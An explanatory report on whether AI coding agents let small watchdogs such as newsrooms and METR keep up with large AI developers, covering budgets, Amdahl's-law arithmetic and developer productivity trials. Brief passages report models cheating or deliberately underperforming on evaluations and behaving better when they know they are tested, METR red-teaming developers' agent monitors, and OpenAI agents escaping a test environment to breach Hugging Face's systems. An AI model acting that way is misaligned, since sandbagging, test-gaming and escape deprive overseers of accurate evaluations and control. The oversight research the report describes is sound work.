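# AI coding agents and the oversight capacity of small watchdog organizations

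## Small watchdogs, large AI developers and the tools both now use

A watchdog organization is a small body outside government and industry that investigates or tests powerful institutions. Newsrooms, campaign groups and nonprofit laboratories all do this work, and a growing part of it concerns artificial intelligence. They examine both public agencies that use AI to make decisions about people and AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Watchdogs typically have a few dozen staff at most, while the largest developers employ thousands and spend billions of dollars a quarter.

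Small watchdogs and large AI developers have both had coding agents since 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code, reads files and searches the web in a loop to carry out a task that a person describes in plain language. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A reporter who cannot program can ask one to collect ten years of council minutes and pull out every payment to a given contractor, a job that used to need a programmer. The AI developers that watchdogs investigate build these agents and use them too. The balance between the two depends on oversight capacity, which is the number of investigations, audits or tests of publishable quality that a group can complete in a year.

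### The watchdogs and their work

Investigative newsrooms are the oldest of these organizations. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in investigative journalism and describes the work as adversarial, with long timelines, strict verification and a focus on information that someone wants to keep hidden. Investigative reporters adopted computational methods early. They were borrowing statistics from the social sciences in the 1960s, and the Panama Papers, an investigation of leaked files on offshore companies, took more than a year and relied on software to recognize, index and search the text of millions of documents.

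Civic-data groups collect government records and republish them in searchable form. Newsrooms sometimes do this too. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom in the United States, runs a free database of American nonprofits' tax filings. Algorithm auditors examine automated systems that rank, recommend or score. Many of them are academics who work with a newsroom on a particular story.

Nonprofit model evaluators are the newest kind of watchdog. They run evaluations, or structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Transluce, which launched in October 2024, tests models and builds software for other testers. More than 25 organizations have used its tool for analysing agents' behaviour, including METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,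 so watchdogs and large developers already use some of the same oversight tools.

The work follows much the same order everywhere, starting with a question. In a newsroom, the question is often whether an accusation is true. At an evaluator, it may be whether a model could complete a given piece of research alone, or whether a second model monitoring the first would detect it pursuing a hidden task.

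Next the team needs material. Reporters request records, negotiate for them, buy them or scrape them (copy them automatically from web pages), and the records are often incomplete, badly formatted and inconsistent from year to year. Evaluators need access to a model instead. Then the team has to build tools. In one of CNTI's examples, the Swiss broadcaster SRF trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases) on authentic and fraudulent Instagram profiles, and used it to expose influencers who bought fake engagement. For its evaluations, METR builds a suite of tasks for agents to attempt. After that, the team analyses the material by running the tool over the whole collection and working out what the pattern means.

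Before publication, a newsroom checks each claim against several sources and often seeks legal advice. CNTI found that many investigative teams choose simpler methods such as decision trees over more powerful neural networks, because a person can read how a decision tree has divided up the data. Evaluators also have to account for the possibility that a model may cheat or deliberately underperform on a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes automated monitors that the group runs over its own evaluations to catch this behavior.

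Watchdogs also have work to do after publication, because companies dispute findings, agencies promise changes that someone must verify, and new models make old results outdated. The same METR report lists five recently measured models from three developers.

### Examining records and testing systems directly

Watchdogs gather evidence in two ways, and coding agents affect each one differently. In records work, they examine existing documents, data and public conduct, such as contracts, tax filings, court files, company statements and archived web pages. In direct testing, they put inputs into a model or platform and record the outputs.

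One group of Dutch researchers, whose work CNTI describes, has used AI to study AI in two projects. With the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer*, they ran a sock-puppet audit of TikTok, which tests a platform through accounts the researchers control. They used an AI model that interprets images to simulate the user. TikTok inferred the user's interests within seconds and began amplifying content about eating disorders within minutes. In a separate project, the researchers used a machine-learning tool and a Google dataset to classify 2.5 million Dutch-language websites whose text had been used to train language models. They found copyrighted journalism, conspiracy content and leaked personal data. The only thing this second project needed from any company was a dataset that already existed.

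Records don't change, so a second reader can open the same filing and confirm the figure. But they cover only what somebody wrote down and the watchdog managed to obtain. A direct test can produce evidence that no document contains, such as what a recommendation system shows to a thirteen-year-old at midnight. However, testing requires access, and the company that owns the system usually sets the terms. Tests of leading models also cost money for every run, and the results can shift when the developer updates the product. METR adds that AI systems typically recognize when they are being tested and behave better during the test.

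Direct tests vary widely in the access they require. The TikTok audit needed only accounts. METR, by contrast, has red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find weaknesses) the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own internal agents. No outsider could have done this without the companies' consent.

### The size of the gap

METR's tax filing for 2024, available in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists revenue of $13.6 million, nearly all of it from donations, and expenses of $8.2 million. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much in a little over an hour as METR spent in all of 2024. The figures cover different periods, and METR has probably grown since 2024, but no plausible growth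 would change the order of magnitude of the gap.

The staff figures are closer together in date. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and a policy team. Anthropic alone therefore has on the order of a hundred times as many staff as METR.

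OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In an appeal to donors from around the end of 2025, Transluce set its fundraising target for the year at $11 million, about 1/1,700 of what OpenAI spent on research and development.

These totals exaggerate the imbalance in one respect, because much of a developer's money buys computing power to train models and serve customers, which has little to do with outside scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on personnel. But a watchdog usually has more than one company to watch, and METR alone has worked with five developers.

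The gap in pay may hurt small watchdogs more than the gap in budgets, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of researchers. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's cost per employee averaged $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that most of that cost was salaries and share awards. Nobody named in METR's 2024 filing received more than about $275,000 for the year, even counting pay from related organizations. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring excellent researchers and engineers is the main constraint on the group's output, and that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay has risen so steeply.

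Philanthropic money for this kind of work is growing. *Support us*, the donor page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists grants of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The larger grant would cover about three hours of Anthropic's current spending.

### How a coding agent works

At the centre of a coding agent is a large language model, the same kind of system that powers a chatbot. A model on its own can only take in text and produce text. A second, more ordinary program called the harness connects it to tools: a command line, a file system, a web browser, a set of software tests. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. They break one cycle of the loop into four steps:

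1. The harness sends the model the history of the job so far. In the first cycle this is just the description of the task.
2. The model replies, and the harness searches the reply for tool calls (requests, in a fixed format, to run a command or open a file) and for a sign that the task is complete.
3. If there are tool calls, the harness runs them. It may ask the user's permission first where a command is sensitive.
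4. If the task is not complete, the harness adds the reply and the results of the tool calls to the history, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a reporter gives an agent a folder of 300 scanned contracts and asks for a table of suppliers and sums. In the first cycle, the model might output a command to list the files. In the second, it writes a short program to extract the text, and the harness runs it. The program fails on forty contracts that are photographs of paper, and the error message goes into the history. The model then rewrites the program to use text recognition for those forty, and so on until the table exists. The reporter can interrupt at any point with a correction, approve each command, or leave the agent to work and come back later. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete, which doesn't guarantee that the sums in the table are right.

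Code completion, the earlier form of AI help for programmers, suggests the next line or block while a person types. It speeds up someone who already knows what the program should look like. A plain chatbot can write a whole program on request, but the user has to copy it out, run it, and paste any error back into the conversation. A coding agent does these steps itself, which matters because most people who have never used a command line get stuck on them. The distinction between chatbots and agents has blurred as developers have given their chatbots tools of their own.

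Developers sell agents either by subscription, at a flat monthly fee with a cap on use, or by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Token costs grow faster than the number of cycles in the agent's loop, because the model rereads the whole history in every cycle. If a job's instructions take 5,000 tokens and its history grows by 2,000 tokens a cycle, the model reads about 1 million tokens over thirty cycles and about 3.8 million over sixty. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost of this rereading. A subscription is usually simpler for a newsroom with occasional jobs, while an evaluator that runs thousands of tests on a model will mostly pay by the token, unless the developer supplies tokens free.

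At the end of 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. METR measures agents partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a human expert needs. Most tasks in its original suite took people eight hours or less. By early 2026, the strongest agents could complete nearly all the tasks in an expanded version, so METR had to design longer ones. METR has also removed finding new security flaws from its website's list of things AI may one day do, since AI systems can now do it.

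Coding agents have been adopted quickly. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for traces of agents and estimated that between 22 and 29 percent of the projects had used one by February 2026. Large, mature projects had adopted agents at about the same rate as small, less mature ones. In the same month, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users, more than triple the number at the start of the year, and promoted the product to "anyone who wants to build software".

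## How a tool that both sides have can change the gap

A coding agent can give a small watchdog an absolute gain, meaning more oversight capacity than it had before. The watchdog makes a relative gain only if its capacity grows faster than that of the institutions it watches. Those institutions can buy coding agents too, so the watchdog can gain capacity and still fall further behind.

### Who benefits more, small groups or large ones?

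In the Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), human rights campaigner Alex Gladstein argues that agents favour small groups. He reasons that rulers already have investigators, public relations firms, designers and banks, while dissident groups typically have none of these, so an agent that can do some of this work helps dissidents a great deal and rulers only a little. He writes that activists can now research, plan and build in hours instead of months, for ten or a hundred dollars instead of ten thousand or more. He adds that open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are already good enough to close the gap.

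The foundation has a stake in this argument, since it trains activists to use agents and has helped build one for them. The essay also gives no count of what any group produced before and after it began using agents. The opponents it discusses are governments, not the companies that make the agents.

The opposing view is that money and skill decide who benefits. CIVICUS, a worldwide network of civil society groups, received 293 responses to a survey of its members, reported in *Civil Society Deployment of AI*. Of these groups, 63 used no AI. More than half of the others used it in very limited ways, mostly to help with research, and only 37 had experience developing their own AI tools. Respondents named money and technical capacity as major obstacles. The two are linked, because a group that can't afford a specialist has nobody to teach the rest of the staff, and cuts in foreign aid have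 left less time for experiments. Some groups also lacked reliable electricity or models that worked in their languages.

CNTI found similar barriers in newsrooms. Reporters and IT staff often struggle to understand each other. A tool built for one investigation is also seldom useful for the next, so a newsroom can't spread the cost over many stories. Small and local newsrooms are the least able to absorb it.

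In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) argues that technology multiplies the capacity people already have and can't replace capacity they lack. He imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer each a computer with internet access and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of their education, contacts and confidence. Toyama concludes that even equal access to a technology widens gaps.

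A simple example shows how much the two views differ. Suppose a small group has the capacity of 2 people and a large institution has the capacity of 200. If an agent adds the capacity of 3 people to each side, the institution's advantage falls from 100 to 1 to about 41 to 1. If the agent instead multiplies each side's capacity by 2.5, the advantage stays at 100 to 1. Toyama expects more capable users to get a larger multiplier, which would increase the institution's advantage.

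Gladstein's argument depends on the tool adding roughly the same capacity to each side. That is plausible if a ruler with a full staff has little use for more help, but an AI developer can put large teams of agents to work on its own code and experiments.

*Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, limits his criticism to general-purpose technology and suggests that engineers build tools especially valuable to the least advantaged. Coding agents blur that distinction because they are general-purpose products that can build a tool for a need too small to interest any company.

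Much of the evidence about barriers also concerns older tools. Several of CNTI's examples are classifiers that a specialist had to train, and the interviews CIVICUS cites date from November 2025. Agents should lower the barrier of programming skill more than barriers such as unreliable electricity or legal fees, which they don't remove.

Schneier and Sanders, in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, expect AI to help both those in power and outsiders. Automation strengthens people at the top of an institution, because an executive can change a model's instructions far more easily than the habits of a civil service. But outsiders can also use AI to do work that once took a well-funded staff, as some challengers to sitting members of Congress did in 2024. *Rewiring Democracy*, an extract from their book in The Preamble, discusses lawyers who use AI to research jurors and rehearse arguments.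 If only rich clients can afford this, it concentrates their power, but a cheap version of equal quality could help other clients compete.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

An agent speeds up only some of the steps in a project. Let *a* be the share of the project's time that those steps take, and let *s* be the factor by which the agent speeds them up. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of *S*:

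S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

The term 1 − *a* is the time that stays the same, and *a*/*s* is the rest of the time after it has shrunk. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

However fast the agent becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *a*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives a hypothetical case. If writing a design takes 20 percent of a project, a tool that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast tool would raise that to 1.25.

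The same formula can compare a watchdog with a developer. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. In this example, an agent makes suitable steps five times faster for both sides, but those steps take up a larger share of the developer's time than of the watchdog's.

| | Watchdog | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time sped up (*a*) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Speed-up of those steps (*s*) | 5 | 5 |
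| Time per project, compared with before | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Overall speed-up (*S*) | 1.47 | 2.27 |
| Highest possible *S* | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The watchdog's capacity rises by 47 percent, but the developer's output grows by a factor of 2.27, so the watchdog's capacity relative to the developer falls by about 35 percent (1.47 divided by 2.27 is 0.65). If the watchdog used to complete ten audits a year while the developer released ten products, the totals would now be 14.7 audits and 22.7 products. Better agents would make the imbalance worse, and with infinitely fast agents on both sides, the watchdog's relative capacity would fall by half.

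The gap narrows only if the watchdog's *S* is higher than the developer's, which is true only if the watchdog saves a larger share of its time. That share is *a*(1 − 1/*s*). In the example, the watchdog saves 32 percent and the developer 56 percent. A faster agent alone won't close the gap, because agents can help with only 40 percent of the watchdog's work and so can't save more than 40 percent of its time. The watchdog needs to find more work for the agent to do.

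Suppose instead that the watchdog had no programmer and did most of its data work by hand. An agent might then speed up, by a factor of 20, tasks that take 60 percent of the watchdog's time. The watchdog would save 57 percent of its time, and its *S* would be 2.33, slightly above the developer's.

The result therefore depends heavily on *a*, and there are two reasons to expect a lower value for watchdogs. First, reporters spend much of their time persuading sources, negotiating for records and visiting places, and an agent can do little of this. Second, as Liang (2026) describes in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, people who work with agents still have to specify the task, divide it up, check the output and correct mistakes. In Liang's model, doubling the task roughly doubles the human effort as long as some decisions are new to the agent. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but the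 total still grows with the task. Most investigations differ from the last one, so they contain many new decisions.

Developers face the same limit in their research, where new decisions are common too. Their advantage may lie more in routine engineering, where automatic tests can check much of an agent's code. Liang's conclusion also follows closely from the model's assumptions, including that agents don't learn during a task. An agent that did learn could need less human help as the job went on.

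Wages can turn a relative loss into an absolute one. CNTI describes a "cost disease" in investigative journalism, where AI raises productivity less than in advertising and public relations. Those industries can then afford higher pay, and newsrooms must match it or lose staff. Evaluators compete with AI developers for researchers in much the same way.

The formula also leaves out the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gain depends on this order as well as on the share of tasks that AI can do. A reporter can leave an agent alone if it can collect, clean and sort a set of records in one run, but has to keep returning if each step must wait for a human decision.

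*Queue & AI* (2026) examines how faster work at one stage can also create a queue at another. If one editor checks every data story in a newsroom and agents triple the number of drafts, the editor's backlog grows and the newsroom may publish no more than before. Having the editor check early results while the agent works on the rest can help.

### Projects that were impossible before

Amdahl's law compares how long a project takes with and without an agent, so it doesn't apply to projects a group could never have done without one. A group that goes from no database investigations a year to two has made a gain that can't be expressed as a ratio. A developer that already employs thousands of engineers is less likely to make this kind of gain.

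Large leaks showed this effect before coding agents existed. CNTI notes that indexing software allowed a search of the Panama Papers that no human team could have done by reading. Coding agents may extend the effect to groups with no technical staff. One writer for ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, had never opened GitHub before May 2026. A month later he had ten public projects there, mostly tools for fundraising, grant compliance and digital health. He built one, a search tool covering about 12,000 grant opportunities, in an afternoon.

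In an example closer to watchdog work, a Nigerian organization told CIVICUS that it had built Value for Money AI, a tool that analyses public audit reports for signs of corruption and drafts petitions to anti-corruption agencies. Many citizens and journalists had struggled to turn audit data into a legally sound petition. CIVICUS does not report how many petitions the tool has produced or whether any succeeded.

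A working tool does not add to oversight capacity if its output isn't good enough to publish. The ICTworks writer makes a similar point about his own software, arguing that a program can give wrong answers without anyone noticing, while a badly printed checklist is visibly wrong. He still wants engineers to handle anything that involves sensitive data or real decisions.

### One proven finding can be enough

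A watchdog also needs only enough evidence to prove a particular claim, not enough staff or tools to match a developer's output. Once it has that evidence, a larger opponent can't make it go away. CNTI recounts how the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used machine learning to search over 100,000 documents from regulators and pick out roughly 6,000 in which a doctor had probably committed sexual misconduct. Its reporters exposed a failure of regulation with a far smaller staff than the regulators had combined.

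A modest absolute gain can determine whether a watchdog finishes an investigation. Suppose an investigation needs 1,000 hours of work and the group has only 700, so it publishes nothing. With the watchdog's speed-up from the table, the same investigation takes 680 hours, and the group can finish it. The developer's own speed-up doesn't change that result.

Relative capacity still matters when oversight means covering everything. Proving a fault in one model reveals little about the other models a company releases that year. A developer with more capacity can also dispute findings faster, or replace a product before auditors finish examining it. The threshold argument is therefore strongest for a specific accusation about past conduct, because a later product update can't undo that conduct.

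### When access is the limit

Cheaper labour helps a watchdog most when labour is what it lacks. Many investigations also need access to records, a platform or a model. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is useful mainly alongside the other.

In CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a Nigerian respondent says the country lacks experts who can audit companies' AI systems for bias. Coding agents might ease that shortage. CIVICUS also describes a case in Argentina, where several organizations asked the government how a new security unit was using AI to monitor social media and received no answer. An agent could draft more requests, but the government could ignore those too. Among all respondents, 45 percent cited secrecy about when and how institutions use AI as an obstacle to oversight, and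 38 percent cited developers' secrecy about how their systems work.

Access can also disappear during an investigation. News organizations relied on commercial satellite images to verify strikes during the US-Israeli war with Iran, until the US government asked the supplier, Planet Labs, to limit distribution. Extra analysis could not replace the images that newsrooms no longer had.

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and access, which is close to zero for strict complements and very large for close substitutes. For commercial software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which makes the two strong complements. To illustrate, if labour and access had the same elasticity and equal weight in a standard economic model of production,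 tripling a watchdog's labour would raise its output by 24 percent, and unlimited labour would raise it by only 26 percent. If labour and access were perfect substitutes, tripling labour would double output.

Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varies all three and looks for different combinations that produce equally good results. Whether such combinations existed depended on the type of audit. Where they don't exist, adding more of a resource the auditor already has plenty of doesn't help.

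Some limits, however, come from the terms of an investigation. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved. Coding agents might have helped them read logs faster, but not investigate anything beyond the agreed questions.

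### Evidence that could settle the question

Counting output at each stage would show where the gains stop. Demirer and colleagues did this for software by measuring code changes, projects and finished releases separately. A similar study of watchdogs would count the records they collect, the datasets they analyse, the claims they check and the investigations they publish. If the early counts rise sharply and publications don't, something later in the process is holding the group back. To compare watchdogs' gains with developers' gains, the study would also need the same kind of data from developers, including how many products they release and how quickly.

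To measure gains from zero, researchers would have to follow groups from before they adopted agents and record both the projects that were new to them and the ones they abandoned, because success stories alone leave out everyone who gave up. For the threshold effect, researchers could count the findings that led to a correction, a court ruling or a change in policy, and track the share of new AI products that anyone outside the company tested.

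Researchers could test whether labour and access are complements by comparing groups that adopt agents under different levels of access. If output rises mainly among groups with good access, the two are complements. If groups with poor access gain just as much, the agents are helping them work around the restriction. Sudden changes in access, such as Planet Labs' restrictions, offer another test, because a newsroom keeps the same staff and tools but loses its material.

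## How much faster coding agents make technical work

The worked example of a watchdog and an AI developer assumed that an agent makes suitable steps five times faster. Most attempts to measure the real speedup come from software development, where programmers divide their work into small tasks and leave a dated record of every change. The results range from a 19 percent slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving, partly because agents improved a great deal between the earliest and latest studies and partly because researchers measured different things.

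### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models of the time. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or code changes, which AI can inflate without any more work getting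 done. Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoided that problem.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The data were reasonably compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2 to 39 percent (the confidence interval), so the trial is better evidence that AI failed to help these programmers than of the exact size of the slowdown. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39 percent among economists and 38 percent among machine-learning specialists.

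Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

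Few watchdogs work under those conditions. A reporter who needs a program to combine ten years of spreadsheets is usually writing new code, not changing code that someone in the newsroom has known for five years. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with substantial speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, although they tested neither. The programmers' misjudgement is more directly relevant to watchdogs. If professionals who had just done the work were wrong by 39 percentage points, a newsroom that asks its staff whether an agent saves time may get an equally wrong answer.

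### A second trial that some programmers avoided

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. A coin flip again determined whether they could use AI on each task. The AI tools by then included agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
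|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18 percent cut in time makes work about 1.22 times as fast, far below the factor of five in the earlier example. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. But METR (2026) thinks these figures probably underestimate the speedup, because the popularity of agents undermined the experiment.

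The trial needed programmers willing to do about half of their tasks without AI. During 2025 a growing share refused, although METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse, so the trial lost many of the people who might have shown the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more programmers from taking part.

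Of the programmers who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting any task that would take twenty hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with an agent, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with an agent. The agent cuts the total time for all ten by about half, but if the programmer leaves out the tenth, the measured saving is only 5 percent.

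The study also lost data after randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI came out too low, which again makes AI look less useful.

The remaining hours were hard to measure because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some could not say how much time a single task had taken. Some also reported that the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so tasks that took the same time were not always done equally well.

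From its conversations with participants, METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it treats the trial as only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent for tasks on which programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing from the sample and had gains similar to the highest in it. The true speed-up could be higher still, because the missing gains could have been larger than any in the sample.

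### Speed gain and value gain

Agents also change which tasks people choose to do. The speed gain, which is how much faster someone completes a given set of tasks, therefore depends on whether the tasks come from a working day before or after AI, as an example in METR (2026) shows. The value gain is a separate measure of how much more useful work the person produces.

In METR's example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. An agent cuts the time for a code change to one hour but does not speed up documents. If the engineer keeps the same split, daily output rises from 0.8 to 4 code changes and stays at 4 documents. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so the engineer must do some of each for the work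 to have any value.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on the old day's tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value gain | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| Speed gain on the new day's tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

The first figure is too low because it doesn't account for the engineer doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. The last is too high because it includes 24 hours of work that the engineer would never have done by hand. The gain in value lies between the two if people choose the tasks that produce the most value and correctly judge how much AI speeds up each one. METR's first trial casts doubt on whether people judge the speedup correctly.

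METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that somebody does only because AI has made it quick. For example, a newsroom might use AI to build an interactive map for a story that would have been just as strong without one. The map might have taken three weeks by hand, so the speed gain is very large, but the newsroom has not completed any more investigations. Oversight capacity therefore depends on the value gain rather than the speed gain.

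### How much METR's own staff gained

METR, itself a small watchdog, has estimated how much coding agents speed up its own work. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the person spent gave speedups of 1.5 to 13 times across the seven staff. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time.

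METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The sessions leave out all the work for which staff didn't use Claude Code. When METR compared the language model's time estimates with people's on 34 sessions, the model's were usually longer, and staff also estimated smaller savings themselves. "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done without AI, inflated the figures as well. They made up about 47 percent of the estimated time in eight pieces of finished work that one staff member reviewed.

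Time away from the agent reduces the gain further. In METR's illustration, a researcher works with an agent for four hours, at four times the usual speed, and spends four hours in meetings. This work would previously have taken 20 hours, so the researcher looks 2.5 times as productive. But a researcher who spent half of each eight-hour day coding before AI would now finish one of those days' work in five hours, a gain of only 1.6 times.

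Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. One question was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. The median reported speed gain was 3 times, which fits the expectation that people use agents partly for less valuable work. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

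These are impressions from an unusual group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had stronger views on AI than those who didn't. Seven respondents claimed a value gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. METR offers four possible reasons:

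- They know from the first trial that people overestimate AI's help, so their answers are closer to the truth.
- They give that finding too much weight and underestimate their gains.
- Their work differs from that of other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to the tasks for which agents help most.

The survey can't show which explanation is right, but METR leans weakly towards the first. If that one is right, the watchdogs' figure looks low mainly because everyone else was too optimistic. The last two would be worse news, because they would mean that evaluators actually gain less from the same tools.

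Only a rough comparison with AI developers is possible. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. If the conclusion is correct, researchers at Anthropic, which METR watches, have gained more from coding agents than the typical respondent in METR's survey believed they had gained.

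### A company that tried to double its output

Trials with a few dozen people can't show what happens when a whole organization uses agents for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company provided unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

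Ten months later it had reached the goal. The average active programmer submitted 44.3 changes in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adoption with the output of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimated that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred among all programmers at once, and may or may not have come from AI. The submitted changes also grew larger, and extra days worked explained at most a fifth of the gain.

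The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as a near-ideal setting, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

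They found that adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This should favour watchdogs, because most investigative data work is new code. But the gain was only about 12 percent when a programmer first started using AI, and grew with use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may simply use agents more, but if the gains come from practice, a reporter who uses an agent twice a year should expect little benefit.

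The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost of tools per code change rose more than tenfold. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by having AI review the code. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but this measure misses many kinds of defect. A watchdog that must stand behind every claim it publishes can leave less of its checking to AI.

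### From more code to more finished work

A code change is only a step toward released software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub from writing code to releasing software. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when these tools were less widespread.

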